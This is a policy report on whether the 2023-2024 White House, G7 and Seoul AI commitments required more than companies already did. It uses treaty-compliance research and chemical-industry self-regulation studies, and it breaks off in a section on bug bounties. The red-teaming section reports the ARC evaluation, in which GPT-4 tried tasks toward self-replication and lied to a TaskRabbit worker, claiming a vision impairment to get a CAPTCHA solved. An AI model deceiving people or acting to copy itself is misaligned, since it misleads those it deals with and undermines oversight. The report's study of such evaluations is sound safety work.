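# Whether International AI Commitments Demanded Anything Signatories Were Not Already Doing

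## The three sets of pledges and the dispute over what they changed

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments published three sets of voluntary pledges, none legally binding, for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The United States government negotiated the White House commitments with seven companies in July 2023. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies whose meetings also include the European Union, adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct that October. The United Kingdom and South Korea obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). The pledges cover matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting them from theft and telling the public what they can and cannot do.

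People disagreed from the first day about whether the pledges required the companies to do anything new. Critics thought the companies had promised to do what they were already doing, while defenders thought the pledges raised the standard, especially for companies that lagged behind. The dispute mattered because the White House presented its commitments as protection for the period before legislation arrived. If the companies had promised only what they were already doing, the commitments gave the public no extra protection during that period.

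### Three texts in ten months

Work on the White House commitments began in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of several AI companies. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported for CNN that the companies and the White House then exchanged drafts for months. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the final version. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) contains the full text, with eight pledges under the headings of safety, security and trust. Among other things, the companies pledged to red-team their models (deliberately try to make them behave harmfully, to find their weaknesses), to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them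 has the model), and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Two provisions in that text affect any comparison with what the companies were already doing. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. And where a pledge mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. So on the day of signing, those clauses covered only future models. Read literally, they also allowed a company still catching up with GPT-4 to release a weaker model without being bound by them, which weakens the argument that the pledges would improve the laggards.

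The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), dated 12 September, added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability to the list of companies. On 26 July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

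This was an American initiative, but its sponsors wanted it to contribute to international efforts. The fact sheet for the July announcement, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 governments the administration had consulted, including the other six G7 members. It also says the administration wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima Process, the G7's talks on AI under Japan's presidency. In the full text, the administration promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Google's Kent Walker said the commitments would support G7 efforts, and Microsoft's Brad Smith hoped they would become part of the discussion of an international code.

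That code, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, followed on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions, several of them close to the White House pledges, and the G7 describes it as "voluntary guidance". Governments adopted the code, but nearly everything in it is addressed to developers, who may include universities and public bodies as well as companies. Each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way. On 1 December, G7 digital ministers endorsed a wider policy package that included the code (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

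No official list of company signatories accompanied the code. In their joint statement, the leaders of the G7 (2023) called on developers to commit to applying it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, urged developers to sign it in the Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), which implies that they had not yet done so. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* likewise reported that governments were trying to persuade companies and had released no list. The closest thing to a signature was Inflection AI's blog post *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which declared the company's support for all eleven actions and said that "a group of leading AI companies", which it did not name, also supported the code. On a generous reading, this post made Inflection a signatory.

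The G7 had also promised to develop ways of monitoring the code. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a scheme under which organisations describe their own practices launched on 7 February 2025. The first responses from 19 companies were published that April. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that hosts the reports, presented a revised version in June 2026, according to OECD (2026). By then more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the framework, IT-Online reported. Pledging to report on its practices commits a company to less than pledging to follow the eleven actions, so these pledges do not make up for the signatures missing in 2023.

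*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), published by the UK government on 21 May 2024, lists the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, including all seven from July 2023. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, all based outside the United States except xAI. The main promise was to publish a safety framework setting out the company's policy on severe risks, the thresholds at which those risks become unacceptable, and what the company will do if they are reached. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all. The frameworks were due by a further summit in France in early 2025. The update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records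 that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

The British government said the Seoul text built on the two earlier ones. It also said companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", acknowledging that some had. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before.

### The argument of July 2023

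The New York Times made the sceptical case on the day of the White House announcement, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. It described the rules as "largely the lowest common denominator" and observed that every company could interpret them differently. It also reported experts' view that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments. It gave the example of security, where the firms had promised to protect the code and data behind their models without specifying what that meant, and had an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway.

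*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, made a similar but milder argument. Apart from the labelling of AI-generated output, its author thought the commitments fairly easy to fulfil, and supposed that some companies could say they already fulfilled them. The author still welcomed the commitments as a step forward.

A White House official, by contrast, told reporters that the commitments would in some cases change the status quo for these companies, FedScoop reported. Officials who spoke to CNN conceded that some of the companies were already carrying out some of the commitments, but argued that the set as a whole would raise standards. As an example, Diamond said that most of the seven already ran red-teaming exercises with their own staff, but that this was the first time all seven had promised to let outside experts test their systems before release.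 This does not establish how many were already using outside testers without having promised to.

Neither side publicly went through the text clause by clause. The Times did not name its experts, and the official, who had an obvious reason to think the deal worthwhile, does not appear to have told reporters which cases he or she meant. Both statements are therefore best treated as hypotheses.

The two claims are also more compatible than they sound. Suppose that seven companies sign a clause on outside testing and that four of them already do it. An expert thinking of those four can correctly say that the clause describes existing practice, while an official thinking of the other three can correctly say that it changes the status quo. The claims contradict each other only if "lowest common denominator" is meant strictly, as a standard that requires no more than the least advanced signatory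 already does. If that held for every clause, no company would have had to change anything. The Times wrote "largely", which leaves room for exceptions, so the disagreement is factual and can be investigated by establishing which companies were doing what on the day they signed.

Some of the other complaints from that July raised different concerns. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told CNN that tech companies tend to offer lip service and then put profit first. He feared that the companies would break their promises, which only makes sense if the promises required something. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the text did not settle when a company may let the public download its model weights, on which Meta and most of the others differed, or specify how red-teaming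 results should affect the decision to release a model. Such omissions are roughly what one would expect if the drafters included only what all seven companies could accept, though Ee and O'Brien do not go that far.

There was also disagreement about how the commitments would affect regulation. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) raised the possibility that they would be used to justify slowing tougher bills in Congress. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, argued the opposite to CNN, saying that outside red-teaming would prepare the way for government oversight, and perhaps for a regulator or licensing body that did the testing itself.

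### Terms, and four classes of clause

In judging who was right about a given clause, this report uses *signatory* to mean a company that has publicly accepted a set of pledges, and *baseline practice* to mean what that company was verifiably doing on the day it accepted them. That day differs between companies. Nvidia made its pledge on 12 September 2023, and Apple followed more than ten months later, by which time industry practice had changed. Because the baseline includes only what can be verified, an outsider will set it too low for a company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing about it, and will then give the pledge too much credit.

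*Codification* means writing existing practice into a pledge without asking for more. *Levelling up* happens when a pledge moves less careful companies toward the practice of more careful ones. A *leader* on a given point is a company whose baseline practice is ahead of most other signatories, and a *laggard* is one that is behind. The same company can be a leader on one point and a laggard on another, since a firm with excellent security may publish very little about its models.

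With these in hand, one can sort the clauses of all three texts into four classes. The example clauses below are invented.

- All signatories were doing it at signing. "Signatories will publish terms of use that forbid fraud." If every company already has such terms, this is pure codification.
- Some signatories were doing it. "Signatories will staff a telephone line, day and night, on which hospitals can report a faulty model." If three companies out of seven have one, the clause codifies the practice of three and may level up the other four.
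- No signatory was doing it. "Signatories will hold back every finished model for ninety days while a government laboratory examines it." Leaders and laggards alike would have to change.
- The clause is too vague to test. "Signatories will give due weight to the public interest." It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly breach this, so there is nothing to compare the baseline with.

The pledges' vagueness was a concern in July 2023, when Axios found no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether the companies had met them. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023), wanted ways for companies to prove they had met the pledges, because measures taken on paper can fall well short of what is needed, especially in security.

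Often only part of a pledge is vague. The security pledge that the Times singled out contains one fairly definite requirement, that only staff whose jobs require it should have access to the weights. But it measures a company's defences against insiders by the protection that company gives its other trade secrets, so the standard varies by signatory. The parts of a single pledge may therefore belong in different classes. The categories "all", "some" and "none" also presuppose a list of signatories, which the Hiroshima code lacks. The best available substitute is the set of leading developers that the G7 was addressing.

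A clause's class describes a single day, so it does not settle *additionality*, meaning how much of a company's later conduct would not have happened without the pledge. A clause that everyone already met might still deter a company from dropping the practice later, and one that nobody met might have no effect because the companies ignore it or were about to do the thing anyway. For example, the companies promised in the White House text to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later. Although the Forum did not exist on 21 July, four large companies are unlikely to have founded an industry body from scratch in five days. The White House drafts may have prompted them to start planning it earlier in the summer, or they may already have had the plan and the drafters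 wrote it in.

Either way, the four companies kept that promise, so they would get credit for *compliance*, which means that conduct matches the pledge, whatever caused the conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scores 16 companies in this way.

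## Why high compliance does not show that a pledge changed behaviour

Compliance scores like those of Wang, Huang and colleagues do not show whether a company would have behaved the same way without the pledge. Political scientists debated the same problem with treaties in the 1990s. Several researchers had noticed that governments keep most of the treaties they sign, even though other governments rarely punish violations, and concluded that punishment matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that this record might only reflect which treaties governments choose to sign.

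### How much a treaty requires

Downs and colleagues illustrate the objection by imagining a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. Orchestras in her district now rehearse 75% less, while a rival district has made no cuts. She attends fifteen concerts in each district, hears about equally few mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to easier music, such as Haydn. Governments also choose which commitments to make, and they seldom put much effort into negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

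By a treaty's *depth*, Downs and colleagues mean how much it asks states to change their behaviour, compared with how they would have behaved if the treaty did not exist. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes: what states were doing when they signed, or a projection of the trend in the years before. These can give quite different results. Suppose companies were already adopting one new safety practice a year, and a pledge requires one more by next year. The pledge has some depth compared with practice on signing day, but none compared with the trend. In an industry that changes as fast as AI, a clause could easily require more than companies did in July 2023 but no more than they would have done by July 2024 without it.

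Countries have complied well with several agreements that required little change from them. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the American and Soviet stocks of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a much better reputation, but most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. Downs and colleagues quote two economists, Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that it codified reductions polluters were prepared to make voluntarily.

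The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, was in their account the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written and the one with the most compliance problems. For example, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000.

Downs and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. So where nobody will punish cheating, we should expect governments either to sign shallow agreements or to break deep ones.

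Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. The START treaty cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40% without any enforcement provision, although they doubt that it changed as much as it appears to, because the Soviet system that would have kept those warheads was about to disappear. The model also covers only promises that signatories are tempted to break, and a company has little temptation to break a pledge to protect its own model weights. The prediction applies to clauses that require a company to make a sacrifice its competitors could avoid, such as delaying a profitable release.

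### The same problem with five developers

Suppose there are five AI developers and a list of ten safety practices. The developers follow 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of the practices, an average of 6, and each would keep following the same number without a pledge. The table shows what three possible pledges would do.

| Pledge | Practices each developer then follows | Developers in compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
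| Follow at least 2, kept by all | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 100% | 6 |
| Follow at least 6, kept by all | 6, 6, 6, 8, 10 | 100% | 7.2 |
| Follow all 10, each developer moves halfway | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 20% | 8 |

The pledge set at 2 is a lowest common denominator, so every developer complies without changing anything. The pledge set at 6 raises the two lagging developers, which adds 1.2 practices to the average. The pledge set at 10 does the most good, although four of the five developers break it. Giving credit for each practice would put average compliance with that pledge at 80%, still below the perfect score of the pledge that changed nothing.

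Comparing compliance before and after signing would not help much either. The share of developers meeting the pledge of 10 practices is one in five both at signing and afterwards, even though the average number of practices rises by two.

Full compliance could even hide a decline among the most careful developers. If the top two treated a pledge to follow six practices as permission to do no more, all five developers would follow six, and the average would return to its original level of 6.

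This does not make a high target the best choice in practice. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every developer moves halfway, and a developer that follows two practices might well refuse to sign a pledge of 10, or sign it and ignore it. Companies that help to draft a pledge also have a say in how high the target is.

### Screening and constraining

The researchers whom Downs and colleagues were criticising are known as the managerial school because they treat broken promises as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue for assuming that states tend to keep their treaties. They reason that governments mostly follow a rule once they have adopted it, because weighing the pros and cons again at every turn takes time and effort. Officials also work by routine, and one who wants to break a treaty openly has to persuade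 colleagues who presume that the government will follow it. Chayes and Chayes think that states that do fall short have usually not chosen to cheat.

They also think that negotiating a treaty can change what a government wants. Preparing a position forces departments with different aims to bargain with each other, and they may discover interests they did not know they had. Something similar could happen inside a company. A firm that spends two months exchanging drafts with the White House has to find out who is responsible for red-teaming and whether they have enough staff, and it may fix any problems before it signs. A comparison that started on signing day would miss this effect of the commitments.

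Chayes and Chayes do not offer high compliance as proof that treaties work. They say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, and that states' propensity to comply is an assumption they adopt because it is useful. They also warn that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes mainly disagree with Downs and colleagues about whether states can reach deeper agreements without threatening to punish violators.

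States that sign a treaty may already differ from those that do not, in ways that explain why they signed. This is called a *selection effect*. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) studies one among states that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. These states promise, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade. In data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, those that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26% of yearly observations, compared with about 76% for those that had not. Some of this gap may be a selection effect rather than an effect of the commitment.

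Much of that gap predates any signature. About four years before states signed, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF's procedure helps explain this, because its staff first encourage a country to remove its restrictions and usually press it to sign only afterwards. Beth Simmons had earlier controlled for measurable differences, such as economic growth, and estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points. Von Stein also tried to control for differences that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She estimated an effect of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost none after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate to selection, depending on how long ago the country had last imposed restrictions.

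On her reading, Article VIII mostly *screens*. Qualifying takes enough effort that only governments that already intend to comply join, so investors can infer that intention from membership. A commitment that *constrains* makes a government act differently than it otherwise would.

In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a government may sign because it means to comply, and later resist a temptation to backslide because it signed. They add that reforms made in preparation for signing may count as part of the treaty's effect, in which case the drop from 70% to 31% is partly evidence in its favour. They also dispute von Stein's statistics. When they removed only her correction for selection and kept her other modelling choices, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction rose from 13 points to 16, which suggests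 that selection explains little of the gap between her results and the earlier ones.

Their own method pairs each new signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar economy and history of restrictions. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large, and matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences within pairs. I would not call the dispute settled, but both sides agree that counting how many signatories comply cannot settle it.

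### Comparing changes

Researchers often deal with the problem by comparing how much signatories changed with how much everyone else did. Suppose the companies that sign a pledge go from an average of 4 safety practices to 7 over two years, while the companies that do not sign go from 3 to 5. Crediting the pledge with the whole rise of 3 would ignore whatever made the others improve as well, perhaps cheaper testing tools or a scandal that alarmed the whole industry. Subtracting the non-signatories' change removes this shared trend:

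(7 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 1

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. The signatories' head start does not bias the result, because the method compares changes, not levels. It requires that, without the pledge, signatories would have gone from 4 to 6, improving by as much as the others. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers with enough earlier data can at least check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before anyone signed.

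This assumption can fail because companies choose whether to sign. Perhaps the signatories were already hiring safety staff and would have reached 7 without the pledge, in which case it had no effect. The bias can also run in the other direction. If companies signed because they were struggling and wanted to deflect criticism, they might have reached only 5 on their own, and the true effect would be 2.

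Imitation by non-signatories causes a different error. Suppose the pledge made one practice an industry norm and non-signatories copied it, going from 3 practices to 5 instead of 4. The shared trend was then 1, and the pledge added two practices for signatories and one for non-signatories. The method still gives an estimate of 1. If non-signatories had copied every practice the pledge added, the pledge would appear to have had no effect.

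Companies may also change before signing because they expect to sign. Suppose the signatories followed only three practices when negotiations began and adopted a fourth so that they could announce on signing day that they already complied, while the other companies adopted nothing new. The pledge's effect is 2, but a count that begins on signing day finds 1. Starting the count earlier would include the fourth practice, but it would also include more changes unrelated to the negotiations.

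### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry offers far more data than AI for testing whether pledges change behaviour. In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the American industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required its members to participate. Under the codes, companies had to reduce pollution but could choose their own targets. They assessed their own progress without mandatory outside verification, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

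King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. The firms that participated in 1990 were dirtier than comparable firms that did not, the opposite of the selection effect in von Stein's treaty. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms have more to gain from the cover a programme provides.

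Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, but that method relies on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore found no sign that the programme helped its members, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. But in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

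King and Lenox also ran a separate test, closer to the comparison of changes, using the years before and after the programme began. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same pace. One interpretation they offer is that the programme helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it directed outside pressure at firms that had not joined. If so, one of the programme's benefits makes it look less effective in this comparison. But the test cannot separate this effect from anything else that changed for non-members around 1990.

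Gamper-Rabindran and Finger revisited the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They thought King and Lenox had relied on poor output data and on too few firms that changed membership status. To account for selection, they looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join the programme without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant, but that pressure would not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. This method works only if lessons from one plant do not make it much cheaper for the company to reduce pollution at another.

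In their raw figures, toxic air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among participants and 2.6% a year among non-participants between 1990 and 2000. After accounting for the plants' characteristics, their past pollution and the decision to join, they found that participation did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, participation raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9%, which would cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. A small subset of plants cut pollution because of the programme, but a much larger subset increased it.

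According to the Duke Chronicle, the programme's defenders pointed out in 2002 that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. This partly answers the criticism, because the studies above mostly concern the earlier version, which had no outside verification.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. King and Lenox cite work by Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets standards for reactor operators, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also pass its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

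### From thousands of plants to a handful of AI companies

Responsible Care and the AI pledges both mostly prescribe activities and leave the results to the company, and neither attached a penalty to ordinary failure. The chemical studies are therefore a reason to be sceptical when an AI company's word is the only evidence that it keeps a pledge. The nuclear case is less reassuring than the small number of companies might suggest, because AI developers compete hard with each other and in 2023 had no American regulator with powers comparable to the nuclear regulator's backing their promises.

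The studies cannot provide an estimate of how much the AI pledges achieved, and their methods would not work well on AI companies because too few signed. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023. Simmons and Hopkins had 66 countries that signed Article VIII and found matches for between 42 and 47 of them, but their interval was still almost 40 points wide. In the example of the five developers, one company going from 2 practices to 9 for reasons unrelated to the pledge would raise the average by 1.4, more than the entire effect of the pledge set at 6.

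There are also few companies to compare them with. The eight firms that joined in September 2023 had been outside the commitments for only seven weeks, too short a time to reveal much. The seven companies that signed in Seoul without having made the White House commitments are a better comparison for the ten months between the two pledges. But six of them are based outside the United States, under different governments and public pressure, so there is little reason to think that, without the commitments, they and the leading American companies would have changed in the same way.

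The other assumptions look no more reliable. The White House chose which companies to approach, and the leading developers had their own reasons to accept, so there was selection on both sides. The months of talks gave companies time to change their practices in anticipation. The sponsors wanted imitation, since officials had said the commitments would raise standards. AI companies also file no equivalent of the chemical industry's toxic release reports, so outsiders have no such record for counting their practices year by year.

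Researchers can still trace individual practices. They can find out when a company began using outside testers, whether it had announced the plan before the talks started, and whether companies that had promised nothing did the same at about the same time. A practice that a company documented in March 2023 cannot be an effect of commitments first discussed in May, but one that appeared in August might be, especially if the company had previously resisted it or its rivals outside the pledge did not adopt it. Researchers cannot turn this evidence into a percentage, and it depends heavily on what companies chose to publish. But they can use it to rule out some claims about a pledge's effects, starting with the claim that behaviour changed because of clauses every signatory already met when it signed.

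## The White House commitments compared with company practice in July 2023

Most of the eight White House commitments contain several demands, and a company could have met one demand for years without considering another. The red-teaming commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which seven companies accepted on 21 July 2023, calls for tests by outside experts, lists five kinds of risk to study and includes a promise to advance safety research. The four classes therefore fit individual demands better than whole commitments.

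OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each publicly described some of their testing by the time they signed, and most of the comparison concerns these three. Amazon, Google, Inflection and Microsoft may well have done the same testing. It is therefore much easier to show that some signatories met a demand than that all seven did.

### Red-teaming by outsiders

The management professor Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, assumed that all seven companies already tested their products and thought the use of outside testers was the new part. Lawyers at Slaughter and May also assumed that the companies red-teamed their models before release, and complained that the commitment did not explain what the testing would involve or who would do it.

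By July 2023, OpenAI had been using outside testers for nearly a year. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks published alongside it in March 2023, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. It eventually engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. They worked with early versions of GPT-4 and with later ones that had some of the safeguards in place.

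The subjects OpenAI's testers examined also match the commitment closely. Signatories promise to give "significant attention" to weapons (biological, chemical and radiological), cyberattacks, the use of tools and other systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. OpenAI's report covers all five, although it has little on the control of physical systems, which the commitment mentions under tool use. The testers also looked at nuclear weapons, which the commitment does not list.

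Some of this testing was fairly elaborate. The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours. Outside cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. Another tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a literature search and a way to check whether a compound was for sale, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug.

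The overlap is close enough that the drafters may have worked from OpenAI's report, or both texts may reflect what safety researchers were discussing at the time. Either way, this part of the commitments codified what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI described the commitments in similar terms when it signed, promising to "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices, though a company's press statement is weak evidence.

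### Tests for self-replication

The commitments also covered a model's capacity to copy itself, which sounds less like routine product testing than the other demands. OpenAI had arranged a test of this too. It gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, early access to GPT-4. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could make more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

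The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

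OpenAI acknowledged that this test was preliminary. ARC could not train the model further for these tasks or test the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI said a reliable judgement would require ARC to do both.

The commitment did not require either of these things. As Ee and O'Brien pointed out, it did not specify whether outside experts would test a model immediately before its release or an earlier version that might still change. OpenAI could have kept its promise by repeating the GPT-4 arrangement exactly, even though that arrangement fell short by OpenAI's own account.

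Anthropic had probably arranged something similar. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, whose list of research includes an update of 17 March 2023 on the evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model, Claude. What the team tested Claude for is not clear from the title. But when the team, then called ARC Evals, announced its first public report, it described partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and a method for assessing whether models can acquire resources and copy themselves.

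Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), which appeared days before the signing, describes red-teaming on a larger scale. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. They covered many risks, from human trafficking to unqualified medical advice, and ran specific tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper mentions no test of self-replication, and Meta probably didn't run one, since the paper lists so many other risks.

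That puts self-replication in the "some" class, though it is less clear how much Meta would have had to do. The commitment requires companies to give the subject significant attention "in designing the regime", meaning their overall approach to red-teaming. A company could comply by discussing self-replication seriously, concluding that its next model was far too weak to copy itself, and running no test. I expect most readers of the commitment would think they had been promised a test, but the wording does not quite require one.

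Anthropic's research on biological weapons risks shows that the public record can miss work a company was already doing. In *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, posted on 26 July 2023, Anthropic disclosed that it had spent more than 150 hours over the previous six months testing its model with biosecurity experts. Most of that work must have taken place before the commitments were signed on 21 July, but an outsider would have found no trace of it that day and might have mistaken it for an effect of the pledge when the post appeared five days later.

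Anthropic wrote in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had supported including red-teaming in the July commitments and hoped for a "race to the top" in safety. This fits the critics' and defenders' accounts equally well, since the clause would codify Anthropic's own practice and might raise its rivals' standards.

### Published results of adversarial tests

The sixth commitment requires companies to publish a report on every significant new model within its scope. The report must cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks, and the results of the adversarial tests the company used to decide whether the model was fit for release.

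OpenAI and Meta were already publishing reports of this kind. OpenAI printed harmful requests next to the answers from an early version of GPT-4 and from the released version, and warned that its safeguards remained brittle in some cases. Meta had three people rate each of its models' answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and published the share of answers that broke its safety guidelines. It also reported that each tester of the smallest Llama 2 model initially found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a violating answer, which fell to 0.45 after several rounds of testing and retraining.

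Meta disclosed much less about weapons than OpenAI, which spent about two pages on the subject. In its paper, Meta described the findings as marginal and said it had mitigated them, but did not explain what the testers tried or found. Either approach would probably satisfy the commitment, because companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible, and they judge that themselves. On weapons, at least, the commitments would not force companies to release more than they were happy to, a question Slaughter and May had raised.

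Anthropic had also published an announcement, *Claude 2*, on 11 July, but it is a product launch and not a full safety report. It mentions an internal red-teaming evaluation that scores the company's models on a large set of harmful prompts. The sixth commitment codified what at least two signatories were already doing, and its main value would have been in binding companies that published less.

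### Security and insider threats

The third commitment requires a company to limit which staff may access unreleased model weights, run a robust programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. An insider threat is a risk from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who copies the weights for a competitor or a foreign government.

Outsiders can say very little about how companies were already watching for disloyal employees, since companies have good reason to keep the details from anyone trying to avoid detection. There is some evidence that the companies knew about the danger. Ee and O'Brien report that, according to the White House adviser Anne Neuberger, the government had already briefed leading AI developers on cybersecurity. This does not show what the developers had done in response.

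This commitment doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes. An auditor with access to the company could check it, unlike a clause too vague for anyone to check. The New York Times' argument that companies would protect their intellectual property anyway is probably right about basic access controls. It is less convincing about insider-threat detection, which costs money and annoys staff, so a young company in a hurry might well postpone it.

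The commitment also covers only unreleased weights. Meta let the public download Llama 2 that month, and the text did not prohibit similar releases.

### Bounties for unsafe behaviour

The fourth commitment requires companies to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include their AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in a company's software.

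OpenAI (2023) had announced a bug bounty program on 11 April, with payments from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional discoveries. SC Media reported that it rewarded 14 findings on the first day, at an average of $1,287.50, or about $18,000 in total. But the program excluded the content of the models' answers, so people who found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, could report it through a separate form but would not be paid.

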